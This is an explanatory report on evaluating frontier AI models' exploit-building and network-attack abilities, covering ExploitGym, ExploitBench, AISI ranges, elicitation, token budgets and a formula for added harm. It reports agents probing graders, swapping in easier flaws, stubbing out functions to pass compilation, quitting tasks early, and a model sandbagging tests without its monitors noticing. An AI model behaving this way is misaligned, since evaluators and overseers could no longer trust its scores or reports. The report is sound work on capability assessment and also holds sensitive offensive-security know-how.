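Ordinary defences stopped about 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. That is a large reduction, but real systems depend on these defences, and 45 exploits would still be useful to an attacker. The ranking of the two models also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel in both conditions, so an assessor worried about Linux servers would draw a different conclusion from one worried about browsers.

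I think of the two conditions as answering different needs.

Runs with the defences off give early warning because they detect an ability before it can beat a fully protected system. Estimates of the danger to ordinary users should come from runs with the defences on.

### What counts as success

A crash shows only that a flaw is reachable, so ExploitGym requires the agent to submit a secret value from each target. The value is freshly generated, and the agent can read it only by running unauthorised code. Mythos Preview captured 226 of these secrets and GPT-5.5 captured 210. Their scores are lower, at 157 and 120, because Wang and colleagues counted only exploits that used the assigned flaw. Agents often found an easier flaw nearby and used that instead. A few gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for a new one.

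Other AI agents judged which flaw each exploit had used. A judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with human experts on all 58 cases compared, and one running on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both times the Opus judge was wrong, it accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself and used only the Opus judge, so 157 may be slightly too high. The lower figures are more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, while 226 and 210 better measure how often the models would succeed for an attacker who just wants to get into an old version of a program.

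Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, replaced the single pass mark with a ladder. They chose 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, and left its defences on, including a sandbox that walls off the memory a web page can use. Their 16 measurable abilities fall into five groups. The model first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the flaw, then gains some control over memory inside the sandbox, then gains it outside, and finally takes over the program and runs code of its choice. Nine models had three runs at each flaw, and the score counts the best that a model achieved across the three. These are the results for five of them:

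| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (not public) | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four models would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. The ladder separates Haiku 4.5, which seldom triggered a flaw, from the other three, which got much further but stopped at the sandbox. An assessor can therefore see which defence is holding and check whether the next model gets past it. Partial progress also matters for misuse because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that an agent had only half built.

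A program checks every rung. For the first, it records which lines of V8 ran, and for the second, it compares the flawed build with the repaired one. For control inside the sandbox and every rung above it, the exploit must pass a new random challenge in each of three rounds. In 429 cases, agents submitted exploits with a hard-coded memory address, and none earned credit because the correct address changed between rounds. Agents also tried and failed to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine.

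Even the highest level falls short of a full attack. Cheng and colleagues explain that code execution in V8 is roughly equivalent to control of one browser tab, which the attacker still has to escape. Lee and Brumley also exclude the work of making an exploit reliable on machines whose exact version is unknown.

### What 18 out of 41 means

Mythos Preview's 18 successes out of 41 come to 44%. With so few flaws, luck in which ones ended up in the set could have moved that figure a good deal. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson formula works well for small samples:

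$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.439), $n$ is the number of flaws (41), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.444 ± 0.145, or about 30% to 59%.

An assessor can therefore say that Mythos Preview's success on flaws like these was not a fluke, since even the low end of the range is nearly one in three. The results don't support the claim that it can exploit most V8 flaws, because the range extends well below one half. They also don't justify ranking it below a rival that scored 21. The same formula gives a range of 0% to about 9% for a model that scored 0 out of 41, so a zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

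For some decisions, the low end of the estimated success rate is enough. Suppose an attacker tries ten similar flaws and has a 30% chance of exploiting each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one working exploit is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. Attempts on similar flaws tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the figure somewhat. But an assessor who only wants to know whether the attacker is likely to get a working exploit does not need a more precise test.

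The interval accounts only for sampling luck. It treats the 41 flaws as a random draw, but Lee and Brumley took them from a public tracker of V8 exploits, which probably favours flaws that people had already exploited. The 44% also counts a flaw as exploited if at least one of three runs succeeded. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of the three runs on the flaws it could exploit, so its rate on a single run would be lower.

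### Getting the model's best work

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, and it starts with turning off the safeguards. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in ExploitGym, so the test would have measured the filters rather than the model's ability. Wang and colleagues used access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic disable such filters for approved researchers. Models can still refuse tasks because of their training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, declined 23, and each refusal counted as a failure.

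A model that gives up early can score as low as one that lacks the ability. Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. In the transcripts, it often decided that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the newer model was safer, but a prompt to keep trying might have changed the result.

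To test whether such prompts help, Lee and Brumley did a second set of runs in which their harness prompted models that stopped early, got stuck or were running out of turns. With the prompts, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview fell from 18 to 16 on code execution, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.5 also reached code execution on one flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which it had not done in the plain harness.

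Jang and colleagues found that the choice of harness had a larger effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Starting from a proof of concept, the model solved 19 of 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. On Windows, it solved 5 of 20 tasks in Claude Code and 6 in OpenCode. No single harness is best for every model and target, so a serious assessment should try several and report which one produced the score.

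Small differences in set-up can also go unnoticed in a comparison. Cheng and colleagues say that all models in ExploitGym ran with identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. The file may have made little difference, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the gap between 157 and 120.

A single run can also miss tasks that a model is able to solve. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on their Linux tasks five more times and got between 8 and 13 successes out of 25 in each run. Across the five runs, it solved 21 different tasks at least once. An attacker can keep whatever works, so this pooled figure is often a better guide to risk than the average, which is more useful for judging reliability. ExploitGym's scores come from single attempts. In ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's total rises from 18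 to 21 when they combine the plain and nudged runs.

### When the model may know the answers

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any one of them achieves arbitrary code execution. This is more generous than Lee and Brumley's best of three. The main doubt about the result is contamination, which OpenAI itself raises.

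In one task the company describes, Astra received the description and patch for a V8 flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and failed to build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024, sketched an exploit for that one, and achieved code execution anyway. ExploitBench's random challenges stop a model from copying an old address, but they don't appear to stop it from using another known flaw in the same old build. Lee and Brumley argue that their automatic checks remove the need for a judge to confirm which flaw an exploit used. This case counts against that argument and in favour of using judges, as ExploitGym does, even though they sometimes make errors.

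Mythos Preview had built an unusually reliable exploit for the same 2023 flaw. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and the developer of an earlier exploit had considered the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview, with 18 successes out of 41, therefore exploited the assigned flaw at least once, while Astra, despite its perfect score, failed to do so in the attempt that OpenAI describes. One flaw can't settle which model is stronger, but Astra's perfect score doesn't mean that it can exploit any V8 flaw it is given.

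To reduce the doubt, OpenAI built a new set in the same format, which *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra achieved code execution far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. This is much better evidence of ability than the 100%, because recall of those particular flaws can't explain it. The set is small, though, so a score of exactly half would have an interval of 30% to 70%.

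Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during this test and used them in its exploit chains. This technically departed from the assigned task, as did the use of a recalled flaw in the older set, but a model that can find new vulnerabilities is more dangerous than one that remembers those found by others.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, without giving it a list of known flaws. Astra found new vulnerabilities in both. In the browser, it built a complete exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Astra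 built a working exploit for one of them, in a database system. Such tests are close to what a capable attacker would attempt, but they yield a few striking successes without showing how often the model succeeds.

These findings helped persuade OpenAI to place Astra in its highest cyber risk category. OpenAI says its published Astra results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its restricted programme for defensive security work, and not the default configuration. The results are suitable for judging the model's ability and for assessing scenarios in which an attacker steals a trusted user's access. Judging what an ordinary paying customer could do requires a separate test with the safeguards on.

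### How a score can mislead

Most of these problems leave traces that an assessor can look for in the transcripts or expose with a second run.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the flaw or an exploit for it | Too high | Transcripts mention published work, or success falls on newer flaws |
| The tester turned defences off | Too high for protected targets | Exploits fail when the defences are back on |
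| The exploit uses a different flaw | Too high for the assigned flaw | The exploit still works after someone repairs that flaw |
| The agent cheats the grader | Too high | Logs show attempts to inspect the grader, or answers fail when the secret changes |
| A report presents attempts as if they were flaws | Seems too high | There are more exploits than flaws in the test |
| The model refuses | Too low | Transcripts contain refusals |
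| The model gives up early | Too low | Failed runs end with most of the time unused |
| The harness suits the model badly | Too low | The same model does better in another harness |
| The tester allows one short attempt | Too low | Repeats succeed on different flaws, or successes are still arriving at the time limit |
| Some flaws are impossible to exploit | Too low | No model or human has ever succeeded with them |
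| The grader rejects good work | Too low | Manual review finds valid exploits among the failures |

It is easy to overlook that a benchmark score depends on how many of the flaws can be exploited and how reliably the results are graded. Wang and colleagues have no known exploit for many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, and some may not be exploitable, so 157 successes could be a much larger share of the exploitable flaws than 17%. On SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser-engine flaws, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI had another agent audit the results instead.

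Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted in the exploit tests, where its scores were very high anyway. But if a future model scores surprisingly low, a transcript that looks like an honest failure would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

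## Measuring what longer runs and larger budgets add

The agents in ExploitGym had to stop after two hours, but an attacker can leave an agent running for a week, start fifty copies of it, and buy as many tokens as he can afford. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.) Short tests therefore understate what a patient attacker could do, and testers have only recently begun to measure by how much.

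### What extended work consists of

Unlike a model that answers only once, an agent with more time can make thousands of mistakes and correct them, as long as something shows it the errors. In the best-documented example, which is harmless, agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes the project. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate it. The agents took 11 days, running mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't neutral, but he gives an hour-by-hour record of the changes.

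The agents added most of the new code, nearly 800,000 lines, on the first day. None of it worked when they finished translating, and they had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before the program would start. In the first full round of tests, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 were still failing, and by the eleventh day the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. A single answer would have given Sumner something like the first day's code, without the ten days of corrections that made it valuable.

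Up to 64 agents worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. A cruder way to use many agents is to give them all the same problem and keep whichever attempt succeeds. This suits exploit building because a program can check the result and a failed attempt in the laboratory uses up only tokens.

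Long projects also involve more text than a model can take into account at once. Sumner discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours before it began, and Claude saved the decisions in a guide that every later agent could read. GTG-10007, the espionage group with a private collection of exploits, similarly used saved notes to continue its research from one session to the next.

The port still took a good deal of one expert's attention. Early on, agents overwrote each other's work. When told to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and corrected the agents' instructions when he saw patterns like these.

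He also had a test suite with a million checks, written in a language that the translation didn't affect. Few malware authors have a comparable suite, although VoidLink's developer got part of the benefit from written specifications and staged tests. The port therefore shows how much software AI agents can produce when automated tests can check their work, but it is weaker evidence about projects without such tests.

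### A Chrome exploit chain in six days

To build an exploit chain, someone has to join parts that may have come from different runs. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, built one against Google's Chrome browser in August 2026. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that XBOW's researchers directed agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The chain combined three previously unknown flaws and ran code on a Windows computer as soon as its user loaded a web page. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a single report.

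The work took six days and, by XBOW's count, about $40,000 in AI charges. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas, built proofs of concept and drafted the exploits. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who built the winning chain with the agents, says a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models existed. That is 24 to 36 person-months of expert labour, compared with about a week of his. Google's payment is good evidence that the chain worked, but the comparison and the division of labour rely on XBOW's own account, and XBOW has a commercial interest in the result.

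The six days also followed months of practice. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. By August it was building exploits from interchangeable parts and keeping spares ready, which it needed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. A skilled team's first attempt would probably take closer to two months, though the same team could later do it in about six days.

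Early in 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude "isn't yet writing" full chains of this kind. XBOW's result shows that a skilled person could build one with a public model by that summer, but it doesn't show that a model can build one alone.

### Did exploit skill come from coding skill?

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. If general improvements in capability were enough to produce this skill, any other developer that trains agents for projects like the Bun port should expect its agents to gain the skill too.

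Other scores rose at the same time. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a security vendor's summary, says the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, up from 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Security training is unlikely to have produced that gain in mathematics, so the model's general ability clearly improved. It remains uncertain whether this improvement was enough to account for the exploits.

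The size of the jump does not by itself disprove Anthropic's claim. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Training on exploits could explain the lead, but so could ordinary progress. An exploit works only if many steps succeed, so a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain in finished exploits.

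Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes an earlier jump to a combination of better reasoning, better-curated training data and better harnesses. The best models' success rate on Irregular's hardest private tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The curated data could well include security material, so this explanation only partly supports Anthropic's.

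A developer could best separate the explanations by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, leaving security tasks out of one copy's training, and comparing their exploit scores at the same budget. If the scores matched, general skill would be the better explanation. The experiment would test only the effect of the later training, because the starting model would already have been trained on a great deal of public writing about security. The developer could more easily publish how many of the training tasks involved finding or exploiting flaws, since the word "explicitly" does not rule out such problems in ordinary coding data.

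Outsiders can compare models from different developers. If two models are equally good at coding and mathematics but one is much better at exploits, security training is one possible reason, though testers would first have to rule out refusals and early quitting, as seen in Opus 4.7. The claim is plausible but so far unproven. A sensible precaution is to run exploit tests on any model whose coding improves sharply, whatever its developer says about its training.

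### AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI measures progress on longer cyber work with a time horizon, as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% in METR's best-known figures. The tasks are self-contained problems in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness. To set task lengths, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each agent can use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

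AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends. The February estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software tasks give 4.2 months at the same reliability.

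The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than the earlier pace of growth. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test is too short to measure its limit.

AISI keeps the token limit low so that results stay comparable over the years, and because without the low limit the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. But the limit understates ability, because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. A run that ends for lack of tokens counts the same as one in which the agent found no workable approach. AISI's simple harness lowers the scores further.

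The later AISI study *More compute, more capability* measured how much the token limit matters. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. As of May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably partly an extrapolation. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

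The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference that large would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

Researchers disagree about whether extra tokens eventually stop helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every period it examined. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such plateau on two simulated networks. These findings conflict less than they seem to. AISI found that scores rise with the logarithm of the budget, so returns already diminish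 steeply. If a tenfold increase in tokens raises the score by some amount, raising it by the same amount again takes another tenfold increase. MIRI also found that the largest useful budget grows over time, so recent models may not have reached theirs yet.

More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. By contrast, on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, the scores of every model that AISI tested levelled off within the model's usual budget.

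A fair comparison of two models gives both the same budget, because higher spending can be mistaken for greater skill. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

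### A simulated attack on a network

To test longer sequences, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. No model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million would have recorded no completions.

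In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished 3. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance, though the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

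The range leaves out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. The agent starts with access to the network, which is small and has known weaknesses. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. Whether it could attack a well-defended network remains unknown, and AISI plans to test this on ranges with live monitoring and incident response.

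### Adding up steps and attempts

A simple model of a long attack treats it as $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, where any failure ends the run:

$$P(\text{finish}) = p^n$$

If an attack takes 32 steps and the agent completes each one with 95% reliability, it finishes $0.95^{32}$, or 19%, of its runs. At 99% reliability, it finishes 72%. A gain of four percentage points per step nearly quadruples the completion rate, so steady general progress can look like a sudden jump in completed attacks.

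An agent that can recover from errors is much more likely to complete the attack. Suppose it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability $1 - 0.05^2$, or 99.75%, and the whole attack succeeds 92% of the time instead of 19%. In AISI's range, a second try only uses more tokens. On a live network, the first failure might crash the target or alert a defender, so some steps can't be retried.

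Real steps also differ in difficulty. If 3 of the 10 runs on The Last Ones completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally difficult and 30% of runs finished, the failed runs would have completed only about 12 steps on average. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that the harder steps came mostly later in the attack. An assessor learns more from which steps stopped the agent than from an average reliability per step.

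Repeated attempts help an attacker, as they did the attacker who tried ten similar flaws. If 3 in 10 runs succeed, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. But a success rate estimated from only ten runs is uncertain. Its 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be between 43% and 99%.

Shared causes of failure can make the calculation too optimistic. Suppose half of all networks contain an obstacle the agent can never pass, and it succeeds 60% of the time on the others. Its average success rate is still 30%, but an attacker who makes five attempts on one randomly chosen network has only a 49% chance of getting in, because every attempt fails on half of the networks. Repeated runs on a single range can't reveal this problem, so testers need several different targets as well as several attempts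 at each.

### Where long runs break down

An agent that fails a long task may have failed the part the task was meant to test, or may never have reached it. Shao, Fang and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (August 2026). In their main task, the agent had to discover a value on a small simulated network, carry out a fixed series of other actions, and then use the value to get final access. The researchers recorded whether the agent had seen the value.

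Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, succeeded in only 5 of its first 15 runs. In nine of the ten failures, it never found the value, but the score alone can't distinguish this from finding the value and then forgetting it. Judging by the transcripts, it seemed to keep trying to connect to the wrong kind of service. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues generated 92 versions of the network and ran the agent twice on each, once with a hint about the services and once with a neutral message of the same length. In the 87 pairs with valid results, the agent found the value 95% of the time with the hint and 66% without it. Once it had found the value, it almost always finished.

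The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash performed very differently in the same experiment, finding the value in 99% of runs with the neutral message but only 79% with the hint. Across all conditions, however, it finished only 36% of the runs in which it had found the value. Its overall success rate with the neutral message was 44%, compared with 64% for the older model.

Shao and colleagues did not establish why the newer model failed later on. One possible cause is the harness, which limited the length of each reply and stopped a run after 12 consecutive formatting errors. The tasks were small and artificial, and both models came from one company, so the percentages are weak evidence about real intrusions. Help designed for one model can hinder its successor, so assessors need to check a harness again before trusting a new model's score, even if it worked well with the previous model.

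Irregular found that in larger environments, models from late 2025 were good at individual commands but had trouble keeping to a plan, remembering the state of the network and changing course after a dead end. People can sometimes make up for these weaknesses with modest effort. Cyber Security News, a trade outlet, describes an experiment by the security firm Hacktron AI in which a model built a Chrome exploit over about a week. The model lost track of long conversations, guessed at technical details and got stuck in loops. A researcher spent 20 hours putting it back on course, and the final exploit was reliable. The run would probably have counted as a failure in a fully autonomous test.

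### Choosing a budget that matches the attacker's

Hacktron's experiment used about 2.3 billion tokens and cost $2,283, or roughly $1 per million tokens. Prices vary between models, but this rate allows a rough comparison between test budgets and the two Chrome projects.

| Work | Tokens | AI cost | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short task in AISI's suite | Up to 2.5 million | About $2.50, estimated | None |
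| One attempt at AISI's network range | Up to 100 million | About $100, estimated | None |
| Hacktron's Chrome exploit | 2.3 billion | $2,283 | 20 hours |
| XBOW's Chrome chain | About 40 billion, estimated | About $40,000 | One lead researcher over six days |

XBOW's bill would have paid for about 400 full attempts at the range, so even a test that looks generous by academic standards may cost less than a minor criminal could afford.

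A rational attacker decides how much to spend based on what the exploit is worth. If one run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a working exploit costs $c/p$ on average. At $100 a run and one success in a hundred, that comes to $10,000, far below the $250,000 that Google paid XBOW. But a tester who made only ten attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. When a single success would matter a great deal, the number of attempts deserves as much thought as the length of each.

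If an attacker isn't paying, the relevant limit is how much he can use before someone notices, not how much he can spend. The activist who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, for example, was spending other people's money.

Time often matters more than cost. An attacker who wants to exploit the patch gap may have only days. For example, one of the PaperCut campaigns began four days after disclosure. A test of this threat would run many agents in parallel for four days. A spy group that wants a private stock of zero-days can wait for months, so its test should allow long runs and let agents save notes.

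The budget should also include the human help that the scenario assumes. To represent a skilled actor, testers might let an expert spend 20 hours redirecting the agent, as in Hacktron's experiment. For a novice, they should provide only the help a novice could, which might be little more than asking the agent to keep trying. Testers should also treat retries differently depending on the task, since the best of many attempts is a fair score for building an exploit but not for delivering it to a live victim.

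AISI suggests a first guess of thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These round numbers grow faster than AISI's own fitted relationship, under which a task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens, so they are too loose to set a limit by themselves. A safer method is to run the same tasks at several budgets and check whether the success rate is still rising at the largest. If it is, and the attacker could afford more, the score is only a lower bound. A tester who can't afford the attacker's full budget should spend most of the available money on a few long runs of the hardest tasks, because a low limit cuts those off first.

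## Estimating the harm a model would add

Harm depends on more than a model's success rate, even when that rate is measured at a realistic budget. A model that exploits half the flaws in a test may add little harm if attackers can already buy similar exploits cheaply, while one that succeeds once in a hundred runs may add a lot if each exploit works against thousands of machines. Assessors therefore split harm into parts they can estimate separately, then compare a world with the model to one without it.

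### The formula

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the added harm as

$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} \, P_j^{\text{AI}} \, h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} \, P_j^{0} \, h_j^{0} \right)$$

Here $j$ stands for one attack scenario, $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the average loss when it does. The label AI marks values with the model, and 0 marks values without it. For each scenario, the assessor multiplies $N$, $P$ and $h$ with the model, subtracts the same product without it, and then adds up the differences across scenarios. The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum will count some attacks twice.

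A model can change any of the three numbers. Building exploits faster allows more attempts, making them more reliable raises the chance of success, and helping an attacker find a victim's backups raises the loss.

### An invented example

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without a new frontier model, 2% succeed and each success costs $2 million, so the baseline is 20 successes and $40 million. If half the attempts use the model and 6% of those succeed, they produce 30 successes. The other 500 attempts still produce 10, so the total is $80 million, of which the model has added $40 million.

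Next, suppose safeguards deny help to 80% of the attempts that would have used the model. Then 100 attempts have a 6% chance of success and 900 have a 2% chance, which gives 24 expected successes and $48 million in expected harm. The model now adds $8 million of that harm.

Finally, suppose an open-weight model is released, and anyone in that same half who isn't using the frontier model now succeeds 4% of the time. Without the frontier model there are 30 successes, so the baseline is $60 million. The unguarded frontier model still brings the total to $80 million, but it adds only $20 million. With safeguards, the total is $64 million and the frontier model adds $4 million.

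| | Total without the frontier model | Total with it, no safeguards | Total with it and safeguards | Added, no safeguards | Added, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight rival | $40m | $80m | $48m | $40m | $8m |
| Open-weight model at 4% | $60m | $80m | $64m | $20m | $4m |

The open-weight model halves the harm that the guarded frontier model adds, from $8 million to $4 million, while victims' losses rise from $48 million to $64 million. A developer who published only the added harm would appear to have become safer, even though more companies were robbed that year. The added harm also depends on the order in which models arrive. If the unguarded frontier model comes first, it adds $40 million and the open-weight model adds nothing, but if the open-weight model comes first, each adds $20 million. A report on added harm should therefore also give the total losses.

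The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 1,000, which is doubtful because the model makes each attempt three times as profitable. If the unguarded model attracted enough new criminals to raise the number of attempts made with it from 500 to 750, the total harm would be $110 million and the added harm $70 million. Better defences could lower these figures.

### Choosing the baseline

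Uplift depends on what the attacker would have done otherwise, and researchers choose different baselines for comparison. A baseline without AI measures the effect of AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs a baseline that includes the models people already have.

The baseline should also include exploits that attackers can already buy. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that free tools contain exploits for many known flaws, and they estimate that a criminal might pay $10,000 to $50,000 for a better one. A model that supplies such an exploit to a gang that would have bought it anyway saves the gang money but may not add any victims. The model may add a new attacker if it supplies the exploit to someone who could not have afforded it.

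Benchmarks seldom make either comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, separate "uplift", where AI helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where AI carries out the attack itself. They use capture-the-flag puzzles, security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string, as a proxy for uplift, but in their tests an agent worked on the puzzles alone. Measuring uplift directly would mean giving similar people the same task with and without the model and comparing their results. Murray and colleagues would like to see such studies, but note that nobody can run a realistic one on a top intelligence agency's hackers.

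Ratios also fail for new kinds of attack. If amateurs never attack power stations today, the baseline is zero, and a ratio can't express an increase from zero. The subtraction in the formula still works, but someone has to guess the number of attempts with no past attempts to base it on.

### Where the numbers come from

None of the inputs comes from clean measurement, though some are weaker than others.

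| Number | Possible sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Police records, incident reports, estimates of how many attacks a gang can staff | Few people record failed attempts, and sources disagree about what counts as one |
| Chance of success | Exploit tests, cyber ranges, expert estimates | Tests cover a few steps and mostly leave out live defenders |
| Loss per success | Insurance claims, victim surveys, police reports | Victims hide losses, and a few huge cases dominate the average |
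| Share of attempts that use the model | AI companies' misuse records, attackers' exposed servers | The records cover only the misuse that someone detected |

Attempts are hard to count partly because it is unclear what qualifies as one. Murray and colleagues found a published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 people were carrying them out, each would have made about 160,000 attempts that year, which is far too many for break-ins but plausible if the source counted every phishing email or scan. Multiplying that figure by a success rate for serious intrusions would produce a meaningless total.

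Losses are almost as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use a global estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Complaints to the FBI in 2024 reported losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that. A model that raised losses by 1% would add $5 billion a year by the first figure and $166 million by the second. The FBI figure is clearly too low to be a global total, but the larger one includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen trade secrets, so it isn't quite the right input for the formula.

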